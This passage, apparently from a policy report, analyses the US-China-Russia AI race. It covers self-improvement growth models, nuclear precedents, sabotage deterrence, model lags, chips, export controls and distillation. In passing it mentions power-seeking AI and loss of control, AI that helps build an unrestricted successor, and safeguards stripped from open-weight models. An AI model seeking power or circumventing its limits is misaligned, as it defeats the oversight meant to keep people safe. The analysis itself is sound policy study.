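Nuclear weapons also protect a country from being overrun better than they protect an island, because a threat to use them is easier to believe when the whole country is at stake. Fearon thought better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. So being first could affect who controls Taiwan even if it couldn't bring down the American or Chinese government.

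### How self-improvement could widen a lead

A lead of a few months is most likely to matter if AI improves itself faster and faster. A rival can then stay the same number of months behind while falling much further behind in capability.

If the leader's capability at time t is 1/(1 − t) and its rival follows the same path 0.1 time units later, the leader is (1.1 − t)/(1 − t) times as capable as its rival. The last column shows this ratio for the same delay under exponential growth that starts at the same speed.

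| Time | Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Leader divided by rival | The same ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9.1 | 11 | 1.1 |

If one unit of time is five years, the rival is always six months behind. The leader takes four and a half years to go from 1.1 times the rival's level to twice that level, and then less than six months to reach eleven times. Under exponential growth, the ratio stays the same because both countries improve by the same percentage each month.

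The growth law is an assumption, and nobody has shown that AI follows it. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that in many models the speed of improvement is proportional to capability raised to some power r. Growth is exponential if r = 1. If r is greater than 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, as in the formula 1/(1 − t), where r = 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite, but such a formula could still describe part of the growth.

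Other formulas give faster-than-exponential growth without becoming infinite at a finite date. In one that Ord discusses, the speed of improvement is proportional to capability multiplied by its logarithm. With the same initial growth rate and delay, the leader would be only 1.3 times as capable as its rival at t = 0.99, and 6.8 times at t = 3. That would give a rival, or a negotiator, much longer to respond.

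Ord also stresses the generation time, which is how long one AI takes to produce a better one. If the first doubling of capability took two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. But training runs, experiments and chip production all take time. If no generation can be shorter than a week, or even a minute, only a finite number can fit into four years, and capability can't become infinite.

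An enormous lead doesn't require infinite growth, however. The size of the lead depends on how long each generation of AI takes compared with the rival's delay. Suppose each generation doubles capability and the rival is six months behind. If a generation takes six months, the leader is twice as capable. If AI shortens this time to one month, the leader will soon be six generations ahead and 64 times as capable. The ratio then stays at 64 unless generations get shorter still.

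Even so, an AI that is 64 times as capable doesn't make an army 64 times as strong. Ord notes that it is unclear what capability should measure in these equations. Some models use computing efficiency, so a 64-fold advantage could mean doing the same work with far fewer chips, with no new abilities.

### Slow armies and stolen models

Turning a better AI model into military strength takes time. If an AI designed an excellent drone swarm, a country would still have to build the factories, buy the parts, train the units and resolve disputes between departments. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same Perry World House volume, assumed that armed forces and governments would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that building AGI would not automatically lead to geopolitical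 dominance. The country that built it would have to use it for specific tasks and do so more cheaply than by other means.

These delays help the follower, which can catch up in AI while the leader is still reorganising its army. They protect least against cyber attacks, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. A sudden advantage is therefore most plausible in cyber operations, whose effects are also the most likely to be temporary.

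The follower could also steal the leader's model. Mueller suggested that China might let the United States reach AGI first and then use espionage to obtain the results. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to do the same if China wins. Theft would be most valuable when the gap was largest. At t = 0.99 in the table, a rival that copied the leader's model could become eleven times as capable overnight. The rival would still have to get past the leader's security and have enough chips to run the model, but a country that relied on secrecy for lasting dominance would be taking a considerable risk.

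### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The closest historical precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which lasted just over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test surprised even those who had forecast its timing more or less correctly.

The American atomic monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obedient. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. The United States could not prevent communist governments from taking power across Eastern Europe. When the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948, the Western powers flew in supplies rather than drop bombs. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* discusses this period under the heading "The futile strategy of atomic monopoly".

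The United States had other advantages. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes it as the undisputed world power of the time, while much of Europe lay in ruins. But it had few bombs, the Soviet army was large, and Soviet leaders could guess that the United States would not destroy their cities over a dispute about Berlin. They also knew that the monopoly would end.

The bomb did give the Americans some leverage. Soviet leaders feared it, and many American officials later believed that their nuclear threats had helped during the blockade. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. An atomic bomb could only threaten destruction, while an advanced AI might spy, disrupt a power grid or design the next weapon without killing anyone, so a leader would probably use it more readily. But the American lead lasted four years, much longer than the few months usually assumed in discussions of AI.

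The monopoly was therefore an advantage, but far from a decisive one, and the arms race that followed put the United States in greater danger than before. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even.

### A race without a finish line

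Falling behind could be dangerous even if nobody can win permanently. *AI Race*, an essay by Prasad and Welch for the newsletter ChinaTalk from the time of GPT-4, distinguishes between definite and indefinite races. A definite race has a finish line, and the result is permanent. In an indefinite race, a country can recover from a loss but always has to worry about its position. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval buildup by Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either country could always build more ships, but each feared being weaker when a war began.

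Prasad and Welch put AI in the second category. If China caught up and expected its advantage to be temporary, Xi Jinping might decide to act against Taiwan before the opportunity passed. They call this pressure "temporal claustrophobia" and want the United States to stay ahead to prevent it. They also expect stronger AI to produce a larger economy, an advantage that helped the Allies outproduce Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

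This is a better argument for staying ahead than the claim that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, because it doesn't depend on superintelligence or on defeating a nuclear deterrent. But it supports a different policy, since in an indefinite race a country can give up some of its lead to work on safety and regain it later, provided that it doesn't become dangerously weak in the meantime.

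One of their examples also suggests that too large a lead can be dangerous. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, they note, because its leaders expected their dependence on America to increase. China could be in a similar position if it fell further behind in AI, especially if Beijing expected the American lead to become permanent. A modest lead might discourage China from attacking Taiwan, but a lead that seemed about to become decisive might provoke an attack.

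### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that expects to lose the AI race could sabotage the leader before it wins. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that countries would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from covert cyber attacks to missile strikes on data centres. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they predicted that neither Xi nor Putin would stand by while the United States gained a monopoly on superintelligence. If every country expected such a response, perhaps none would seek a monopoly.

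In the RAND example with c = 5, a country gets 77 by racing alone and 70 if both hold back. If it expected sabotage to reduce the 77 by more than 7, it would prefer mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt. Sabotage could therefore be useful without destroying the whole AI industry, as long as it took away what a country gains by racing alone.

The threat of sabotage is hard to make credible. A rival has to know that a dangerous project exists and where it is, and has to distinguish an attempt at dominance from ordinary commercial development, which uses similar data centres. It has to act before any harm has been done, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack. The leader could also protect its model by storing copies at many sites.

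Escalation is another danger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might risk war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Deterrence could therefore be weakest when sabotage would be easy and safe, and strongest when sabotage could start a nuclear war.

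The Lowy Institute article on the "suicide region" rejects the comparison between the AI race and nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, a country that fired first still had to fear retaliation. But if the winner of the AI race takes everything, the loser cannot retaliate, so each country has a reason to launch an unsafe AI before its rival can.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents this argument as a formal model. An AI is worth V and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π (pi), and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each country D. The follower gets a share S of the AI's value. The payoffs are:

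- Leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it doesn't affect which the country prefers. If S is below one half, the country will want to lead whenever V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But leading has a positive expected value only when V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. When V is between these two thresholds, countries rush to deploy an AI they expect to leave them worse off.

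For example, let I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 200. A country will want to deploy first if the AI is worth more than 12.5, but it can expect to benefit only if the AI is worth more than 62.5. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 112.5 and leaves the first unchanged, so a worse disaster enlarges the suicide region but doesn't deter anyone from deploying.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower gets almost nothing. With D = 200, the suicide region disappears if the follower's share is about 44 percent. A follower with secure nuclear weapons and access to cheap or stolen models may keep much of what matters to it.

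Tan also assumes that if one country waits, the other will deploy at the same moment with the same chance of disaster. Suppose a more careful rival had a 90 percent chance of success instead of 80 percent. If the AI is worth 50 and the follower gets nothing, a country should let its rival go first whenever D is above 300. If the rival would also wait, the country can avoid the risk of disaster by waiting. The model describes a country that is certain its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI, and deterrence and diplomacy are meant to change that belief.

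Sabotage could still work even if the winner would take everything, because the saboteur strikes while its own forces are intact. The objection is stronger if sabotage is unreliable, since a government that expected to dominate the world might accept a high risk of losing some data centres.

In Root's RAND model, countries carry out sabotage in equilibrium rather than only threatening it. Root then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition made the competition more intense and less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising because in the model by Abraham and colleagues they could help sustain restraint. Together, the two models suggest that repetition helps only if the punishment for cheating is worse than what the countries already do to each other. MAIM could turn into constant low-level sabotage, which would slow both countries without making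 either feel safe.

Governments' willingness to take such risks may depend on what they believe about being first. In a RAND policy exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants who cared more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding. Exaggerating the advantage of being first could therefore make a crisis more likely, even if no decisive advantage is possible.

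### How could a leader reassure its rivals?

A leading country could try to avoid sabotage by convincing its rivals that it would not use AI to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this restraint. Unlike holding back, it would let the country keep developing AI at full speed. But a promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because every leader would make one, including a leader that planned to break it.

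Expensive gestures don't solve this problem. The United States could spend $100 billion on a show of goodwill, but an aggressive government would spend it too, since it would gain even more than a peaceful one from not being attacked before it was strong enough to dominate. A promise backed by America's reputation is better, because breaking it would damage that reputation. But a country with a decisive advantage might no longer care what others thought of it. A new president might also have different aims, and having so much power could change the current president's aims.

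Patell and Guest see more promise in having a country put up something it gets back if it behaves, such as valuable assets held in escrow that it would lose if it attacked. To deter the most aggressive government, the assets would have to be worth more to it than world domination.

A leader could also try to make aggression impossible by building AI systems that refuse to help undermine another country's sovereignty. Developers currently can't make such refusals fully reliable, and a rival couldn't easily check that the United States had no secret system that lacked them. An AI limited in this way might also invent something harmless that others could turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the limits.

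Reassurance doesn't have to be perfect, though, because a rival will also be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and who would get it first. Suppose Beijing sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 percent chance that it would then try to destroy the Chinese state. The combined risk is 10 percent. If Beijing would attack at a risk of 8 percent or more, lowering the last figure to 30 percent would reduce the combined risk to 7.5 percent and prevent war. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Patell and Guest think a combination of imperfect measures could work. They suggest regular diplomacy, respect for sovereignty in the written rules that guide AI systems, and legal limits on how the government uses those systems.

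A country can also make itself harder to hurt. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) calls for the United States to protect its AI industry and prepare for an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. Resilience would make coming second less dangerous, which would give a country less reason to race.

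### Being overtaken, going to war or losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They say debates about international relations usually cover the first two dangers and neglect the third.

They describe several ways a race could lead to war. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and some governments might let AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. A race would also make Taiwan more valuable, because its factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips.

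Losing control of AI would be worse still, and a race makes it more likely by crowding out safety work. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI systems emerging by 2043. Such systems might be weak or easy to stop, so this is not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

Rendall and colleagues also challenge the argument that a lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner made that argument in 2024, and the model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports it. But a lead helps only if the leader uses the extra time to work on safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. The United States would also have to reach superintelligence without China attacking first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. If it isn't, an American sprint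 could cause it to start.

They recommend safety research that countries can do alone and then share. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to fire one by accident. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The suggestion is practical and needs little trust, although some safety methods could also make a rival's AI more useful.

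The main gap in their case is that a country can also lose by holding back. They show that racing is dangerous in three ways, but a government needs to know how each danger changes if it slows down. The table gives invented probabilities for a country whose rival keeps racing, on the assumption that two hurried programmes are more dangerous than one.

| Outcome | If the country races | If it holds back alone |
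|---|---|---|
| Its rival overtakes it | 30% | 60% |
| Major war | 4% | 3% |
| Loss of control over AI | 10% | 6% |

Holding back makes the country 30 percentage points more likely to fall behind and 5 points less likely to suffer a catastrophe. It should therefore hold back if a catastrophe would be more than six times as bad as being overtaken. If nuclear deterrence survives, being overtaken might leave the United States like Britain or France today, with less influence than the strongest power but little danger of invasion. Human extinction would clearly be more than six times as bad. If deterrence fails, being overtaken could mean losing independence, and a government might well decide to race.

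## How far behind are China and Russia?

A country that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so the risk depends on how far behind they are. In late 2026, most estimates put China's best public models four to nine months behind the best American ones. Russia has no comparable model and relies heavily on American and Chinese technology.

### Measuring the Chinese lag

Researchers estimate China's lag by asking how long ago an American model could first do what the best Chinese model does now, since nobody can observe how long a follower will need to match today's leader.

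The main official estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. It gives American and Chinese models the same tasks, estimates each model's ability from the results, and compares the release dates of models with similar ability. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model released in June 2026 by the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai. The model's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cyber operations it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months. CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind.

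Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Some estimates rest on expert judgement, such as that of the China analyst Dan Wang, who wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
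|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber operations | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Freedom Frequency | Expert judgement | 6 to 9 months |

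News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the gap in scores fell to 6 percent in June 2026, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent.

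A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability, because good models all score close to 100 percent on easy tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much depends on the choice of test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% |
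| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Building cyber attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The average gap is about 3 percentage points on the first two tests and 37 on the last two. PortBench is also private, so developers can't train their models on its questions. Zhipu's own results placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

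### The Kimi K3 scare, and models nobody can buy

In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had upset estimates that the US led by six to 12 months. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5, on only 12 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, though it beat the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30.

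A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so about 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

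That gap may have narrowed quickly. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that a safe six-month lead no longer existed in critical areas such as cybersecurity. But its own example implies a lag of about five months, only slightly less than six.

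Unreleased models make the gap harder to measure. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind the best public American model that CAISI tested and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, which was not public. Comparing release dates can also misstate the gap. Suppose a Chinese model matches an American one that was released six months earlier and finished three months before that. The real lag is nine months, minus the time the Chinese company held back its own model. Chinese companies may also have stronger unreleased models, but their shortage of chips makes a large hidden lead unlikely.

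Six or seven months is a reasonable central estimate of China's lag in public models. The lag is shorter on familiar tasks and probably longer on hard ones. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it might grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Computing power

The difference in computing power is much larger than the difference between the models. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much power the buildings could use, and worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside.

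The site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had the computing power of an estimated 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent confidence range is 36,000 to 141,000 chips, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Only two of the other Chinese sites reviewed seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

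By late November, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page put the American site at about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips, the Ascend 910B and 910C, by the end of March 2026. Even if all of them performed as well as the newer 910C, they would total about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, less than that single American site.

The gap in total computing power between the United States and China is smaller, because China also has Nvidia chips and its computing power is spread over many sites. Wang estimated that the United States has about seven times as much as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the figure at nine. But companies train the models, and each country's chips are divided among many companies. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* used an older estimate that China had about 15 percent of the world's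 advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. By that estimate, a national project that pooled two thirds of China's share would have 10 percent of the world's total, at least as much as OpenAI.

Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia soon. Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). One obstacle for Huawei is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would leave Huawei producing about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western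 chips for training when they could get them.

A lag of about seven months seems short for a country with one ninth of the computing power. If better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, those gains would take two years to make up for a ninefold disadvantage. In seven months, they would make up for less than a twofold one.

Part of the explanation is that no company uses all its chips to train its best model. American companies also need them to serve customers and try out ideas, many of which fail. A Chinese company can concentrate on what has already worked. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A company short of chips can still collect enough for one excellent model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

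### Export controls and the H200

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker chips designed to stay within the limits, and the US government repeatedly tightened the rules. On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was much better than anything Nvidia could legally sell in China before, though it was not Nvidia's best chip.

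Supporters of the decision hoped to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and to deprive Huawei of customers. Opponents feared it would give away America's main advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. Those chips would provide about twice the capacity of Colossus 2.

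Sales on that scale did not follow quickly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department limited exports to half the volume that Nvidia sold in the United States and required independent tests of the chips. According to Reuters, Chinese customs officers at first turned the chips away, but Beijing later approved a batch of several hundred thousand. In late February Nvidia said it had not yet earned anything from these sales and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

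Beijing's hesitation suggests that it also saw the danger of depending on Nvidia, but China still did not have enough chips of its own. In September 2026 Huawei shelved the international launch of its AI chips because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). American policy can therefore still greatly widen or narrow the gap. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and distillation, though it would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors.

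### Energy, money and talent

China is stronger in energy. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and ARI's *The Weakest Link* suggests that its central planning and control of key materials may help it build capacity faster. The United States still has more data centre power, and electricity has limited use without chips. But if China solved its chip problem, American companies waiting for grid connections could lose much of their advantage.

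American technology companies have more money to spend on AI than Chinese ones. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while the largest American technology companies together were spending several times that amount every year. Chinese start-ups have even less to spend than Alibaba. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese company, MiniMax, combined.

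Wang noted that many Chinese researchers move to America for higher salaries, more chips and talented colleagues. Those who stay are also very good. mtslive's *America First* credits Chinese laboratories with several techniques that American companies now use. But according to TheWhiteBox's *US China War Guide for 2026 Part Two*, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models gave Chinese companies a "20% or less" chance of beating OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. He had no obvious reason to understate Chinese companies' chances, except perhaps to ask for more chips.

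### Why China gives models away

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This gets Chinese models into foreign products even though China lacks the chips to serve the whole world from its own data centres. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies adopt these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as American ones.

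The Committee also described open-source AI as part of a Chinese state strategy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of creating lasting dependence on Chinese technology. Chinese models may not stay open. Some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

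Open weights also help everyone else catch up. An attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall them, and the Committee noted that users can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese companies also learn from American models by distillation, which means training a model on a large number of a stronger model's answers. A company can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights or knowing how it works. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and many developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own large models. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models.

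In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The House Homeland Security Committee later wrote that federal investigators had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts to get the answers they wanted. The committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models.

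Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique during talks with the United States in July. Distillation is a standard technique, but that does not answer the accusation that companies used false identities to break their suppliers' terms. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

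The technical evidence favours the second view. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) argues that developers mostly use distilled answers to prepare a model for later training. The biggest gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems with checkable answers and gets a reward for solving them. This stage takes a lot of computing power, and a company can't complete it just by copying. The author's company, Zyphra, distils other companies' models, which gives him relevant experience and a reason to defend the practice.

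Distillation may still save months, because it gives a follower a good starting point and is faster and cheaper than paying human experts to write the same material. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general tests and so badly on difficult cyber attacks. A model can learn the style and common methods of a stronger one without learning to solve its hardest problems. But a shortage of chips for reinforcement learning would produce the same pattern. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) reported that analysts thought greater efficiency had also helped.

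No public evidence reliably shows what share of China's progress comes from distillation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) suggested separating what China could achieve with its own chips, data and researchers from what it gets from the United States. Besides distillation, the American contribution includes smuggled chips, purchased training material, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants. Without the American contribution, China would probably be much more than seven months behind.

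### Is China racing to AGI?

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims for more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers science, factories, consumer products, public services and government. It continues the industrial emphasis of the 2017 plan and sets no date for building AGI.

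Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a powerful tool and are not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the emphasis on other kinds of progress to both Beijing's priorities and the limits that Chinese companies face. It is therefore unclear what these companies would do with more chips, since a company that can't afford to lead in the largest models has good reason to say that cheap and useful ones matter more.

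Other evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, including William Hannas, have argued that China takes AGI seriously and is pursuing it by several routes, some of which don't involve large language models.

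Chinese executives state their AI goals more clearly than their government does. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and the ultimate aim was superintelligence.

Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI while the state mainly wants industrial strength and independence from American technology. Beijing could change its priorities quickly if it came to see AGI as decisive. A large national project that took chips away from ordinary companies would be strong evidence that it had. In November 2026, Horinger, one of the country's largest AI sites, still appeared to serve many different users.

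### Russia

None of the comparisons of leading models above includes a Russian one. The best-known Russian models come from Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and Yandex, an internet company. In November 2025 Sberbank published a preview of GigaChat Ultra, which it said it had trained from scratch. The model has 702 billion parameters, or learned numbers, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Yandex said in 2025 that it had started training YandexGPT 5 Pro from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Russian companies can evidently build useful systems, especially in Russian, but they are not leading AI development.

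Russia's shortage of computing power is much worse than China's. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned the export of advanced chips to Russia, and Nvidia left the country. Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace. Russia has no producer of advanced AI chips comparable to Huawei. About 100,000 IT specialists also left the country in 2022, according to Russia's digital minister.

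Smuggling helps Russia, but on a small scale. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia within a few months. If each held eight H100-class chips, that would be about 8,900 chips, or 11 percent of the estimated capacity at Horinger. Under its national strategy, Russia aims to raise its supercomputing capacity from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. Microsoft's Eagle supercomputer reached 0.56 exaflops on a standard test with 14,400 H100s. If the strategy uses the same measure, Russia's target is equivalent to roughly 26,000 H100s, about a third of Horinger's current estimated capacity.

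Military AI needs far fewer chips. A drone that recognises a vehicle can run on one small computer, which is cheap and easy to smuggle. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said it had found Nvidia Jetson computers in captured Russian drones, including the V2U, which it said could search for and choose targets without an operator. These finds show that export controls have not kept useful AI chips out of Russian weapons, though Ukraine has an interest in publicising them, and the hardware doesn't show how well the software works.

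The war also gives Russia experience that most armies lack. Both sides collect huge amounts of drone footage, test new systems in combat within weeks, and copy what works. Some of the progress comes from simpler technology than AI. When jamming began to cut the radio links to drones, both countries worked on machine-vision software that could guide a drone through its final approach. Russia also attached drones to long fibre-optic cables, which were a cheap and successful alternative because jammers can't affect them. Ukraine soon did the same.

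Russia is therefore a fast follower in weapons but not a contender to build AGI first. It could become more dangerous by using models that others build. Kimi K3 would fit on about three servers like those in the Indian shipment if compressed to half a byte per parameter, so 1,111 such servers could run about 370 copies. Russia could use these copies for cyber attacks, propaganda or weapons research. In January 2025, Putin also ordered his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI.

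Russia could disrupt a slowdown more than its AI models would suggest. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a United Nations resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported. It could refuse to join an agreement, steal a model or sabotage a data centre, and its nuclear arsenal would make it hard to punish. But it lacks the chips to overtake the United States and China in training if they slowed down. The argument that the West can't slow down because of Russia is therefore much stronger for drones than for superintelligence.

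### The missile gap

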